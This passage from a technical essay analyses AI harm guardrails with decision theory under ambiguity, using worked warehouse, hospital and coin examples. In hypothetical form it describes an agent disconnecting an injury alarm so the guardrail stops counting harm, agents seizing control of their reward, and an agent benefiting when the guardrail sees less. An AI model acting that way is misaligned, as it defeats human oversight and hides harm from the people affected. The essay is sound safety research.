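Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described choices that many reasonable people make and that break this principle. In one example, an urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but for either colour they would rather draw from the urn with known contents.

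A different urn tests the principle directly. It contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Each bet pays $100 if it wins and nothing otherwise. The last two columns show the lowest and highest expected payment across all possible contents of the urn.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | $33 | $33 |
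| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | $0 | $67 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | $33 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | $67 | $67 |

People often prefer a bet on "red" to one on "black", and a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". If they were maximising expected utility, the first preference would mean that red is more probable than black. The second would mean that black is more probable than red, since yellow is in both bets, so no assignment of probabilities satisfies both preferences. Ellsberg reports that many people, including Savage, wanted to keep their choices even after thinking about the axioms.

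A rule based only on the worst possible payment can't explain these choices either, because every bet might pay nothing. A rule based on the lowest *expected* payment can, because that payment is higher for red ($33) than for black ($0), and higher for black or yellow ($67) than for red or yellow ($33).

Ellsberg called the missing factor *ambiguity*. It depends on the amount, type, reliability and consistency of the evidence. Ambiguity can therefore be high even when there is plenty of evidence, if the evidence conflicts or has little to do with the decision.

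### Maxmin expected utility

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) found axioms under which people judge each act by its lowest expected utility. An *act* specifies a lottery with known odds for each possible state of the world.

Most of the axioms are standard. People are assumed to rank all acts consistently and to prefer some acts to others. Their rankings don't jump when the odds change very slightly, and an act that is at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall.

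The unusual axioms concern mixtures, such as tossing a coin to decide between two acts. *Uncertainty aversion* means that if two acts are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. Suppose an urn may contain any proportion of red and black balls, and a correct bet on the colour drawn pays $100. Betting on red and betting on black each have a lowest expected payment of $0. If a fair coin decides which colour to bet on, the chance of winning is one half whatever the urn contains, so the expected payment is $50. The mixture is a hedge because the urn contents that make one bet worse make the other better.

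Classical expected utility theory rules out any benefit from hedging. Its independence axiom requires that if people prefer one act to another, they still prefer it after both acts are mixed with any third act in the same proportion. If bets on red and black are equally good, mixing each with the bet on black must leave them equally good, so tossing a coin to choose between them can be no better than betting on black. *Certainty independence* weakens this axiom by applying it only when the third act is constant, meaning it gives the same lottery in every state. A constant act can't serve as a hedge, so mixing it in gives people no reason to change their preference.

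The theorem states that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there are a utility function u and a closed, convex set 𝒞 of probability distributions such that people rank each act f by

V(f) = minimum over P in 𝒞 of the expected value of u(f) under P

A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. The preferences determine 𝒞 uniquely, and they determine u except for its zero point and scale.

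The cautious bound is a special case of judging actions by their lowest expected utility over the plausible set. If harm has a utility of −1 and no harm has a utility of 0, an action's expected utility is minus its harm probability, so its lowest expected utility is minus its highest harm probability. The plausible set is not convex, but adding all the weighted averages of its members does not change the highest harm probability. The refusal threshold C corresponds to a constant act, a lottery that causes harm with known probability C, and the guardrail refuses any action that is worse than this lottery.

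A guardrail that uses the cautious bound therefore follows a consistent set of axioms, even though it violates the sure-thing principle. But the theorem does not determine which distributions belong in 𝒞. The axioms can be satisfied whether 𝒞 contains one distribution or every distribution. They also don't require 𝒞 to contain the truth, so a separate argument is still needed that the true hypothesis is probably in the plausible set. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypothesis class may not contain the truth, also takes minima over convex sets.

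### Using data to choose the set

The closest relative of the plausible set in economics comes from Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*. Their decision maker has many theories about how the data arose and, after each observation, keeps only those that explain the data nearly as well as the best one. In the simplest version, each theory is a single parameter value θ, and the decision maker keeps it if

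P(D | θ) ≥ α × (the highest likelihood that any theory gives to D)

The decision maker then evaluates every option by the lowest expected utility over the theories that remain.

For the two chemicals in the warehouse, the posteriors are 0.6 for inert, 0.3 for irritant and 0.1 for explosive. Assuming equal prior weights, the likelihoods are 1, 0.5 and 0.17 times the highest. Setting α to 0.1 keeps all three hypotheses, while setting it to 0.2 removes the explosive one, as in the ranking test for the plausible set.

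The two tests differ when the prior weights are unequal, because the simplest version of the likelihood test ignores those weights. It therefore keeps false hypotheses that fit the data as well as the true one, however complicated they are, whereas the plausible set can drop them if their prior weight is low enough.

The two methods also give different guarantees. Epstein and Schneider note that their simplest test matches a standard large-sample test with a critical value of −2 log α. For a single unknown parameter, an α of about 0.15 corresponds to a 5 percent chance of rejecting the true value at one fixed time. The bound for sequential data limits the chance that the true hypothesis ever leaves the set. In both methods, an excluded hypothesis can return if later data favour it.

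Epstein and Schneider also allow for things that nobody can learn. In one of their examples, an urn contains five black or white balls. A coin toss has fixed the colour of one ball, and the other four include at least one of each colour. If the urn never changes, the decision maker eventually learns what it contains and the ambiguity disappears. In a second version, a new administrator replaces the other four balls before every draw, and nobody knows how the administrators choose. The decision maker can still learn the colour of the fixed ball, but not which balls the next administrator will choose.

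Suppose 60 percent of a very large number of draws are black. The decision maker concludes that the fixed ball is black, because with a white one, every urn would have had to contain three black balls to reach 60 percent. But the next urn may contain anywhere from two to four black balls, so the probability that the next ball is black could still be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. If a black ball meant harm, the cautious bound would stay at 0.8 forever. A Bayesian who believed all the draws came from one unchanging distribution would settle on 0.6. That prediction is correct if the administrators keep behaving as before, but it may be too low if they change.

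Epstein and Schneider say that this learning rule has no axioms of its own, and defend it as a plausible account of how people think. *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity* presents a later model with a different plausibility test, based on expected log-likelihood. Under that test, some ambiguity can remain even when the urn never changes. So a designer cannot work out what α should be from either the axioms or the learning models.

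### Smooth ambiguity

Maxmin expected utility treats a hypothesis either as fully relevant or as irrelevant. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, keep the weights. Their rule first calculates the expected utility under each hypothesis, then applies an increasing function φ to it, and only then averages:

V = sum over all τ of P(τ | D) × φ(expected utility under τ)

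If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary averaging. If φ is concave (curves downwards), bad hypotheses get more weight than their posteriors. A concave φ makes people dislike gambles over which hypothesis is right, just as a concave utility function makes them dislike gambles over money in ordinary risk aversion.

For harm, a simple choice is φ(x) = −x², with expected utility x between −1 and 0. We can express the result as the known harm probability that would be equally bad, which for this φ is the square root of the average squared harm probability. In the warehouse, the average square is 0.6 × 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.0004 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.0252, so the result is 0.16, between the average of 0.062 and the maximum of 0.5.

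Klibanoff and colleagues argue that their model separates how uncertain people are from how much they dislike uncertainty, whereas maxmin expected utility combines the two. A large set 𝒞 could reflect either great uncertainty or a strong dislike of it. The plausibility threshold α has the same problem. It must be below δP(i*), so a low α may reflect either a demand for a very small failure probability δ or a belief that the true hypothesis is complicated. In the smooth model, the posterior represents the uncertainty and φ represents the attitude to it. As φ becomes increasingly concave, the result approaches the maximum over all hypotheses with positive weight. The economist Larry Epstein challenged the model in 2010 with new thought experiments like Ellsberg's. A reply, *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, argues that these experiments pose no difficulty for the model and leave the separation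 intact.

The original axioms for the smooth model involve bets on which probability distribution is the right one. Nobody could settle such a bet between the true hypothesis and another that has always made the same predictions. In *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, Denti and Pomatto (2022) instead derive the model from preferences over ordinary acts. They also study a special case where the decision maker believes data can reveal the true distribution. This case resembles the i.i.d. setting, where the posterior converges to the truth.

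### Penalising implausible weights

The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent worked on policies that remain good when a model is somewhat wrong. In their *multiplier* rule, an imaginary adversary chooses the probabilities that make the outcome worst, but pays a penalty for moving away from the original ones. Applied to the weights of hypotheses, with h(τ) for the harm probability under τ, the rule gives

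maximum over all weights Q of [sum over τ of Q(τ) × h(τ) − λ × KL(Q ‖ posterior)]

The KL divergence measures how far the adversary's weights are from the posterior, and λ sets the price. The maximum has a simple formula:

λ × ln [sum over all τ of P(τ | D) × e^(h(τ)/λ)]

In the warehouse with λ = 0.1, the three terms in the sum are 0.6 × e^0.1 = 0.66, 0.3 × e^0.2 = 0.37 and 0.1 × e^5 = 14.84. They add up to 15.87, whose logarithm is 2.76, and multiplying by λ gives 0.28. The adversary reaches this value by raising the weight of the explosive hypothesis from 0.1 to 0.94. This raises the expected harm to 0.47, and the penalty of 0.19 brings it down to 0.28. A λ of 1 penalizes changes to the weights more heavily and gives 0.074, close to the average. A λ of 0.01 gives 0.48, close to the maximum.

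The smooth rule gives the same formula if φ is an exponential function, which Klibanoff and colleagues show is the case of constant ambiguity aversion.

*Variational* preferences allow other penalties. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, give axioms for ranking an act f by

minimum over all distributions p of [expected value of u(f) under p + c(p)]

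Here c(p) is the penalty for using p. If c is zero for every distribution in a set and infinite outside it, the rule is maxmin expected utility. If c is λ times the KL divergence from a reference distribution, it is the multiplier rule. Their theorem therefore gave the multiplier rule an axiomatic basis after macroeconomists had already adopted it.

### Averaging over the worst share

A simpler compromise is to average over only the worst share s of the posterior, which is known in finance as expected shortfall. With s = 0.2, the worst fifth in the warehouse consists of the explosive hypothesis, with a weight of 0.1, and another 0.1 from the irritant one. The result is

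(0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.02) / 0.2 = 0.26

With s = 1 this is the posterior average, and with any s up to 0.1 it is 0.5. The rule satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms because it is the highest average over all reweightings that give no hypothesis more than 1/s times its posterior weight.

The next table shows how the rules respond as evidence accumulates against the explosive hypothesis while the inert hypothesis stays twice as probable as the irritant one.

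| Rule | Explosive at 0.1 | Explosive at 0.01 | Explosive at 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| Smooth, φ(x) = −x² | 0.16 | 0.052 | 0.015 |
| Worst fifth | 0.26 | 0.044 | 0.020 |
| Multiplier, λ = 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.096 | 0.015 |
| Cautious bound, α = 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

With a refusal threshold of 0.1, all the rules between the average and the maximum refuse the warehouse plan at first and allow it once the probability of the explosive hypothesis falls to 1 percent. They also allow an action whose harm probability is 0.062 under every hypothesis, which the average does not distinguish from the original plan.

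With a fixed λ, the multiplier rule becomes less cautious as harm becomes rarer. If all three harm probabilities were a hundred times smaller (0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.005), the average, the worst fifth and the cautious bound would shrink by the same factor. But the multiplier rule with λ = 0.1 would give 0.00063, hardly more than the average of 0.00062, even though the worst hypothesis is eight times as dangerous as the average. This happens because the exponential function is almost a straight line over such a narrow range. Developers who want to limit a catastrophe to one chance in a thousand would need a λ of about 0.001 or smaller.

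### What the compromises can guarantee

None of these papers is about bounding the true probability of harm, but we can derive bounds from the result that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true hypothesis never falls below δP(i*).

For the worst-share rule, let s be at most δP(i*). As long as the posterior of the truth is at least s, one of the permitted reweightings puts all the weight on the truth. The rule takes the maximum over these reweightings, so its estimate is at least the true harm probability. The rule therefore has the same guarantee as the plausible set.

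In the warehouse with equal prior weights and δ = 0.05, s is 0.0167 and the estimate is 0.5. If the posterior of the explosive hypothesis falls to 0.005, the estimate falls to 0.16, while the plausible set with α = 0.016 excludes the hypothesis and gives 0.02. The worst-share rule thus avoids sudden jumps. Its disadvantage is that unlikely hypotheses can add up. If a thousand hypotheses predict certain harm and each has a posterior of 0.00002, their total of 0.02 exceeds 0.0167 and the estimate is 1. A cut-off at 0.0167 would exclude them all.

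For the multiplier rule, an adversary who puts all the weight on the truth pays λ times the logarithm of 1 divided by the truth's posterior. With probability at least 1 − δ, it follows that

true harm probability ≤ multiplier estimate + λ × ln [1 / (δP(i*))]

In the same example, the extra term is 0.41 when λ is 0.1, so the bound is 0.69, which is worse than taking the maximum. When λ is 0.01, the bound is 0.52, but the rule is then almost the same as taking the maximum. At most settings where these rules are noticeably less cautious, they no longer guarantee anything useful about the true hypothesis.

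### Changing plans and avoiding information

The sure-thing principle also helps keep plans consistent over time. In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008, revised and published in 2009 as *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*), Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that giving up the principle leads to behaviour that most economists would call irrational.

Their examples use an urn with the same proportions as Ellsberg's. Suppose a bettor will choose between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" after learning whether the ball is yellow. The bettor plans to choose "black or yellow", which wins with probability 2/3 whatever the mix of black and yellow balls. When the ball turns out not to be yellow, the bettor updates every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule. The probability of red is now at least 1/3, while the probability of black may be 0, so the bettor switches to "red or yellow".

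This change of plan is called *dynamic inconsistency*, and it can cost money. If choosing later requires a small fee, the bettor thinks it is worth paying because they plan to bet on black or yellow. After switching, they have in effect paid the fee for "red or yellow", a bet that was available without one. A bettor who expects to switch would rather not find out whether the ball is yellow, even if the information is free.

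Economists have proposed several ways to avoid this. Epstein and Schneider built their learning model on a theory that requires the set of distributions to be *rectangular*. This means that combining one member's probability of an event with another member's probabilities given that event always produces a distribution in the set. In the urn example, such a set would have to include a distribution that gives red a probability of only 1/9, although everyone knows that a third of the balls are red.

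Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff instead let the bettor discard any distributions that would overturn the original plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that the bettor's beliefs then depend on past spending. Suppose the bettor chooses between a $10 bet on red and a $10 bet on black, and can pay in advance to win $10 on yellow as well. If this costs $3, the bettor pays, and then bets on black after learning that the ball is not yellow. If it costs more than $3.33, the bettor declines and then bets on red. The bettor has the same evidence about the ball in both cases, and the only difference is the money already spent.

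Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, replies that a theory of ambiguity can have at most two of three properties: it allows all attitudes to ambiguity, people in it stick to their plans, and their choices depend only on what can still happen. In his view, giving one up is a choice between models, not a sign of irrationality. He also argues that the far-sighted bettor dislikes losing control over the later choice, not information itself. If the bettor could commit to a plan in advance, free information would never hurt, because the plan could ignore it.

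Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain Ellsberg's choices differently. In ordinary life, the person who offers a bet often knows more or can influence the odds, so it is wise to avoid bets with unknown odds. People apply this habit to urns, where nobody is manipulating anything. However, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) accept in *Rejoinder* that averaging does not answer every question, since Bayesian methods do not determine what makes beliefs reasonable.

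### Which objections apply to a veto

A guardrail that only blocks actions avoids several of these problems. It does not place bets or make plans, and it never has to discard a hypothesis to protect an earlier decision. Its bound depends only on the data and the action under consideration, so money already spent can't change it.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also argue that worrying about not knowing the true probabilities makes little sense if, as the statistician Bruno de Finetti held, true probabilities don't exist. This is an objection to the harm bounds' assumption that a true hypothesis exists, not to being cautious once we accept that assumption. Their explanation of Ellsberg's choices even favours caution in a guardrail, since they consider caution sensible in this kind of situation, where the agent that proposes actions may know more than the guardrail and may have different aims.

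*Dilation*, which is harder to dismiss, happens when new information widens the range of probabilities whatever the information turns out to be. Epstein and Schneider give a mild example with their changing urns. At first, the probability that the fixed ball is black is exactly one half. After five draws, three of them black, a decision maker with α = 0.1 puts that probability between 0.4 and 0.8. With α = 0.001, the range is wider after 20 draws than after five, although it eventually narrows.

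A guardrail can have the same problem. Suppose a fair coin toss has decided whether a container holds acid. If it does, opening it injures someone with probability 0.1, and if not, opening it is safe. A lamp on the container shows green or red, but nobody knows which colour means acid. The two hypotheses about this are equally probable, and before the lamp's colour is known, both give a harm probability of 0.05. Afterwards, one hypothesis gives 0.1 and the other gives 0, whichever colour the lamp shows. The cautious bound therefore rises from 0.05 to 0.1, while the posterior average stays at 0.05. With a refusal threshold of 0.08, the guardrail would allow opening the container before the colour is known and refuse it afterwards.

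The bound is correct both times. Before anyone looks at the lamp, the true harm probability is 0.05. Afterwards it is either 0 or 0.1, and a guarantee that covers every context has to allow for 0.1. The inconsistency still makes the system less useful and gives the agent a reason to avoid information. An agent that seeks approval for its actions is more likely to get it if the guardrail never observes the lamp.

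Siniscalchi's point about commitment suggests a remedy. The guardrail could evaluate a whole procedure in advance, including what the agent will do for each colour of the lamp. "Open the container whatever the lamp shows" has a harm probability of 0.05 under both hypotheses, so the guardrail would allow it. The developer then gives up the risk limit on each action, because the agent may open the container when the risk is 0.1. This may still be safer if stopping halfway is dangerous. For example, if the agent has already shut down the ventilation to open the container, a guardrail that changes its decision when the lamp comes on could cause an accident.

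## Harm that the data do not record

Bayes' rule can only use recorded data, and some harms are never recorded. Suppose the warehouse agent has stored the two chemicals together every day for years, and the logs contain temperatures, stock levels and injuries on site. Under one hypothesis, the fumes are harmless, while under another they cause lung disease decades later, when nobody connects it with the warehouse. Both hypotheses give the same probability to every entry in the logs and differ only on whether harm has occurred.

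Such hypotheses are *observationally equivalent*. The ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their prior weights, as it does for the twins that disagree about the untried valve in the chemical plant. Here, though, the agent takes the action every day, and the logs still contain no evidence that favors either hypothesis. Bengio mentions a milder version of the problem in his 2024 post, where several causal models can fit even an infinite amount of passively collected data. Experiments can separate those models, but they can separate the two hypotheses about the fumes only if somebody measures something new, such as the workers' lungs.

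### What missing records leave open

Statisticians have a similar problem with missing test results. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (Gustafson, 2020) discusses an HIV survey of 787 people with 699 negative results, 52 positive results and 36 missing ones. The infected share of the sample could be anywhere from 6.6 percent, if all the missing results were negative, to 11.2 percent, if all were positive. Testing more people in the same way would show more precisely how often results go missing, but not what the missing results would have been. If every possible share of positives among the missing results is equally likely under the prior, every share remains equally likely under the posterior, whatever the data.

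An analyst could instead assume that positive and negative results are equally likely to go missing. The data cannot test this assumption, yet when Gustafson gives equal prior weights to the models with and without it, the model with it gets a posterior probability of 0.79. This happens because the models also predict different shares of missing results, which the data do show. Under the model without the assumption, the expected share is near one half, but the actual share is under 5 percent. With unlimited data, the posterior probability of the assumption would settle between 0.4 and 1, depending only on the share of missing results and not on whether the assumption is true.

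A system's prior could make it confident that unrecorded harm is rare, for reasons that have nothing to do with harm. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) describes other situations in which a prior determines a quantity that the data alone cannot.

Gaps in a log can also matter when developers change a guardrail. In one example from *agent-risk* (2026), harm occurs at either the first or the third step of a task, but the log records only that it occurred. A stricter guardrail that stops the task at the second step would prevent harm at the third step but not at the first. The log is consistent with any split between the two, so the probability of harm under the new guardrail could be anything from 0 to 1. Recording the step at which harm occurs would remove this uncertainty.

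In another example, a guardrail that allows every proposal replaces one that blocks them all. The old log does not record whether the agent was working from out-of-date information. The new guardrail leads to damage with probability 0.1 or 0.9, depending on how often the information was out of date, and the old log looks the same in both cases.

### One theorem fails and the other survives

The theorem for i.i.d. data requires each hypothesis to be a different distribution over observations. If several hypotheses match the true distribution, their combined posterior still converges to 1, but the prior alone determines each one's share.

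The largest-product rule can then stay wrong no matter how much data arrive. Suppose the true probability that the fumes make a worker ill is 0.3, and an equivalent hypothesis puts it at 0.1. If the posteriors settle at 0.2 for the true hypothesis and 0.8 for the milder one, the products are 0.06 and 0.08. The rule therefore selects the milder hypothesis and gives an estimate of 0.1, a third of the true risk. The posterior average stays at 0.14, which is also too low.

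The theorem for sequential data does not need the hypotheses to be different. If the true hypothesis has a prior weight of 0.001 and δ is 0.05, any α below 0.00005 keeps it in the plausible set with a probability of at least 95 percent. When it is in the set, the cautious bound is at least 0.3.

The theorem's guarantee applies to both hypotheses because they generate the data equally well. The ratio of a hypothesis's posterior weight to its prior weight is P(D | i) / P(D), which is the same for all equivalent hypotheses. Either all of their posterior weights stay above δ times the corresponding prior weights, or none do. One failure probability therefore covers every equivalent hypothesis with a prior weight above α/δ, and the developer doesn't have to know which account of harm is right.

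A false hypothesis that predicts harm the data do not record also stays in the set, which makes the guardrail permanently overcautious. It may block a harmless action that agents have taken thousands of times. Simulators and test rigs can correct this only if they measure what the logs leave out.

### A register that can fail

Bengio and colleagues also consider data that include harm, but only through a recording process that might fail. Suppose the warehouse keeps an injury register. Under the *occurrence hypothesis*, H = 1 means that someone was injured, while under the *record hypothesis* it means that the register shows an injury. The hypotheses are otherwise the same.

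While the register is accurate, the occurrence hypothesis and the alternative make the same predictions. The data therefore leave the ratio of their posterior probabilities at its prior value and give no reason to prefer the occurrence hypothesis.

Suppose the agent disconnects the alarm that feeds the register, and a camera then shows an accident that injures a worker. The register stays blank. The record hypothesis describes the recording process, so it gives a blank entry a probability of almost 1 in this situation. If the occurrence hypothesis gives it 0.01, a ratio of 3 to 1 in favour of the occurrence hypothesis becomes about 33 to 1 against it. After a recording failure, the logarithm of this ratio falls on average with each observation on which the two hypotheses disagree, and Bengio and colleagues warn that the drop may be dramatic. If these are the only two hypotheses and α is 0.00001,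 three missing injuries remove the occurrence hypothesis from the plausible set, and the guardrail then treats disconnecting the alarm as a way to prevent harm.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) had described the same confusion in an idealised agent that learns its goal from rewards. People send a reward to show that they like something about the world, but the agent may conclude that they like the sending of the reward itself. No observation can refute that conclusion, and it gives the agent a reason to take control of its reward.

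The sequential theorem does not prevent the occurrence hypothesis from dropping out after the failure, because that hypothesis then no longer generates the data. Before the failure, both hypotheses generate the data, and both stay in the plausible set with probability at least 1 − δ if α is below δ times the smaller of their prior weights. If the smaller weight is 0.001, an α of 0.00001 limits the chance of losing either hypothesis before the first failure to about 1 percent. That chance approaches zero as α does.

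Bengio and colleagues suggest using this period to prevent the failure. If tampering with the register counts as harm under the occurrence hypothesis, the cautious bound is high for any action that the hypothesis predicts will lead to tampering. The guardrail rejects such actions, so the register keeps working and the occurrence hypothesis stays in the set used to assess the next action.

This requires more than a low α. The occurrence hypothesis must identify tampering before the data contain any examples of it, including indirect methods such as persuading workers not to report injuries. Accidental failures also matter, because a dead alarm battery affects the posteriors in the same way as sabotage. Small risks also add up. If the guardrail allows actions that each have a 0.001 probability of tampering, the chance of at least one instance of tampering in a thousand independent actions is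 63 percent.

A failure would do less damage if the hypotheses treated the injury and the register entry as separate variables. Under one such hypothesis, harm means the injury itself, and the register shows every injury unless the alarm is off. This hypothesis makes the same predictions about the entries as the record hypothesis, even after somebody disconnects the alarm, so the ratio never changes and the sequential theorem still covers it. But it takes longer to describe, so it has less weight under a simplicity prior, and α must be lower.

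The 2026 design for a disinterested predictor from LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, makes a similar separation for text. It stores most documents as facts about communication, such as "this source claimed X", and represents the truth of X by a separate, unobserved variable. If that variable means what its name suggests, a guardrail can predict whether an injury will occur instead of whether someone will report one.

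### Several meanings of "harm"

In his 2024 post, Bengio proposed describing harm in ordinary language instead of by labelling examples, which he argued an AI could too easily overfit. The description might come from a democratic process or a document such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The AI would then consider every plausible interpretation of it, each as part of a separate hypothesis.

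Suppose a hospital tells its scheduling agent not to "harm patients", and the agent proposes to postpone an operation. The table shows three readings of the instruction.

| Reading of "harm" | Posterior | Harm probability |
|---|---|---|
| Injury by hospital staff | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Any worsening of health | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Worsening of health or serious distress | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The posterior average is 0.087, and the cautious bound is 0.60 if all three readings are in the plausible set. With a refusal threshold of 0.1, a guardrail that uses the average allows the postponement, while one that uses the bound refuses it. The bound protects the patient if the hospital meant the broadest reading. But if a reading is broad enough to include the pain of surgery, operating is also harmful, and the guardrail would refuse both options.

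The three readings agree about what will happen to the patient, so medical records cannot show which is correct. The sequential theorem still covers each reading that, combined with the correct physical model, has a high enough prior weight. If the physical model has a prior weight of 0.001 and a reading gets 5 percent of that, their combined weight is 0.00005, and α must be 20 times lower than for the physical model alone.

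Written discussions of harm can provide evidence about what people mean by the word, but only through what people say. The same texts fit both "harm is what people call harm" and "harm is what people would call harm if they knew all the facts". These definitions differ exactly on the harms that stay hidden, which only the second includes.

### Keeping the intended reading

None of this helps if the system has already dismissed the reading its designers intended. In the LawZero paper, Bengio and colleagues require *semantic coverage*, which means that the predictor must not confidently exclude the intended reading unless the data logically rule it out. Any remaining ambiguity should appear as uncertainty in the predictor's answers.

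They assume that a predictor with enough data and computation will have this property, and give an informal argument for this. A variable named "the worker was injured" has to fit paraphrases, translations, contradictions, measurements and reports from many sources. A variable with a different hidden meaning would usually fit some of them badly or take longer to describe. They propose testing the assumption with pairs of closely related queries, such as a statement and its translation, or a fact and a report of it.

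The argument is weakest for unrecorded harm. Two meanings of a variable that differ only on unrecorded events fit the evidence equally well, so only the prior can separate them, and "whatever the register shows" may be the simpler meaning. The tests can't separate them either, because nobody knows the right answers for unrecorded events. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the same research programme, Bengio says he cannot completely rule out that the variables' meanings will drift.

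The "ELK" in the title stands for *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting a model to report what it has learned about things that the training data do not show directly. Bengio offers a partial solution. He argues that, with enough data and computation, the predictor's confident answers will be reliable even if it does not report everything it has learned, and that developers can treat an uncertain answer as a reason not to act. Future harm is rarely certain, so he would ask whether its posterior probability lies in a given range, a question with a definite answer. For the warehouse fumes, a perfect predictor would correctly report a posterior probability of 0.14, although the true probability is 0.3, because the posterior depends on how the prior is split between the two equivalent hypotheses.

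Semantic coverage also helps LawZero's guardrail less than it would help one that takes a maximum, because LawZero's guardrail uses the posterior average. In the hospital example, the broadest reading sets the cautious bound but adds only 0.03 to the average.

Considering many interpretations of the designers' definition of harm protects against misunderstanding it, but not against what it leaves out. If designers define harm as injury to people, an action that kills only the fish in a river may have a low probability of harm under every plausible interpretation. The LawZero paper calls the choice of the harmful event "an important and very difficult normative question" and leaves it to humans. It adds that a definition able to withstand optimization pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. The paper does not require a perfect definition, because in its design the definition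 affects the guardrail and the safety analysis but not the predictor's training. In the talk, Bengio says that deciding what is right and wrong should be a social choice, "hopefully in a democracy".

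## When no hypothesis in the class is true

Every harm bound so far assumes realizability, meaning that the true hypothesis is in the class and has a positive prior weight. An almost correct hypothesis does not satisfy this assumption, because the proofs use the exact probability of every observation. The three rotor hypotheses in the centrifuge example assign a probability of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 to vibration on a slow run. If the real rotor vibrates with probability 0.2, or with a probability that changes with the room's temperature, none of the three hypotheses is true, which statisticians call *misspecification*.

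Bayes' rule does not reveal when every hypothesis in the class is wrong, because the posteriors still add up to one and so some hypotheses still look probable.

### A fair coin and two biased hypotheses

Bengio and colleagues use a coin to show that the i.i.d. theorem fails without realizability. One hypothesis gives heads a probability p above one half, and the other gives it 1 − p. The prior gives each hypothesis a weight of one half. The coin is actually fair, so neither hypothesis is true.

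If p = 0.8, each head multiplies the ratio of the two posteriors by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each tail divides it by 4, so the ratio is 4 to the power of heads minus tails. Because the coin is fair, this difference is a random walk with no drift, which reaches every level infinitely often. The posterior of each hypothesis therefore keeps swinging between values arbitrarily close to 1 and values arbitrarily close to 0.

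The posterior is also rarely split evenly between the two hypotheses. After 10,000 tosses, the number of heads typically differs from the number of tails by about 100, which makes the ratio about 10^60. There is about a 93 percent chance that one hypothesis has more than 99.9999 percent of the posterior, although the two are equally wrong.

Suppose the first hypothesis gives some action a harm probability of 0.5 and the second gives it 0.01. With a plausibility threshold of α = 0.01, the plausible set after 10,000 tosses contains both hypotheses only about 2 percent of the time. The cautious bound is 0.01 almost half the time and 0.5 otherwise. These errors don't average out quickly, because a random walk can stay on one side of zero for very long periods.

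Adding the missing hypothesis solves the problem. Even with a prior weight of one in a million, "the coin is fair" typically has a higher posterior weight than either rival within about 100 tosses.

### The closest hypothesis

The two biased hypotheses are equally far from the truth in KL divergence, the average rate at which evidence builds up against a wrong hypothesis. If one hypothesis is closer than all the others, the posterior usually settles on it. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior eventually lies within a set of parameter values that he called the asymptotic carrier. When this set contains several values, as with the coin, the posterior need not converge to a fixed distribution over them.

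Later work extends the result to richer models under extra conditions. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* shows that the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence and describes how fast it does so. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (2013) gives two examples in which the prior supports the closest hypothesis, but this is not enough to make the posterior concentrate near it.

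Bengio and colleagues note that their i.i.d. theorem can be adapted by replacing the true hypothesis with the set of closest ones. But the harm bound is then only as good as the closest hypotheses' predictions of harm, which may be poor.

Suppose the real rotor has a flaw that none of the hypotheses describes. It vibrates on a slow run with probability 0.2, and at full speed it injures someone with probability 0.5. "Worn" is the closest hypothesis, with a divergence of 0.026 nats per slow run, compared with 0.044 for "sound" and 0.193 for "cracked". At first, the plausible set includes "cracked" and the cautious bound is 0.364, not far below the true risk. With α = 0.001, "cracked" drops out of the set after about 30 slow runs on average. The bound then falls to 0.020, a twenty-fifth of the true risk, and further slow runs never correct it.

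The hypothesis closest to the truth in KL divergence can be wrong about harm even if the data record every injury. Suppose each observation consists of a routine reading, which is high with probability 0.5, and an injury report, which is positive with probability 0.001. Hypothesis A is right about the readings but gives injuries a probability of 0.0001. Hypothesis B is right about injuries but gives high readings a probability of 0.55. A's divergence is 0.0014 nats per observation and B's is 0.0050, so the posterior concentrates on A. After 10,000 observations, about ten injuries will have occurred where A predicted one, yet the evidence favours A by about 36 nats on average. KL divergence weights each outcome by how often it occurs, so a small error in the probability of a frequent reading can outweigh a tenfold error in the probability of a rare injury.

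If the system also acts, there may be no single closest hypothesis. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) studies learners whose actions affect their data, and weights each model's divergence from the truth by how often the learner has taken each action. The posterior follows whichever models are closest for the current mix of actions, and this mix may never stabilise. A guardrail could cause the mix to cycle. Suppose one hypothesis describes slow runs well but wrongly implies that fast runs are safe, while another describes fast runs well, including their danger. Data from slow runs shift the posterior towards the first hypothesis, so the guardrail allows fast runs. Data from the fast runs then shift it towards the second, so the guardrail blocks them, and new data from slow runs shift the posterior back towards the first.

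### More data and worse hypotheses

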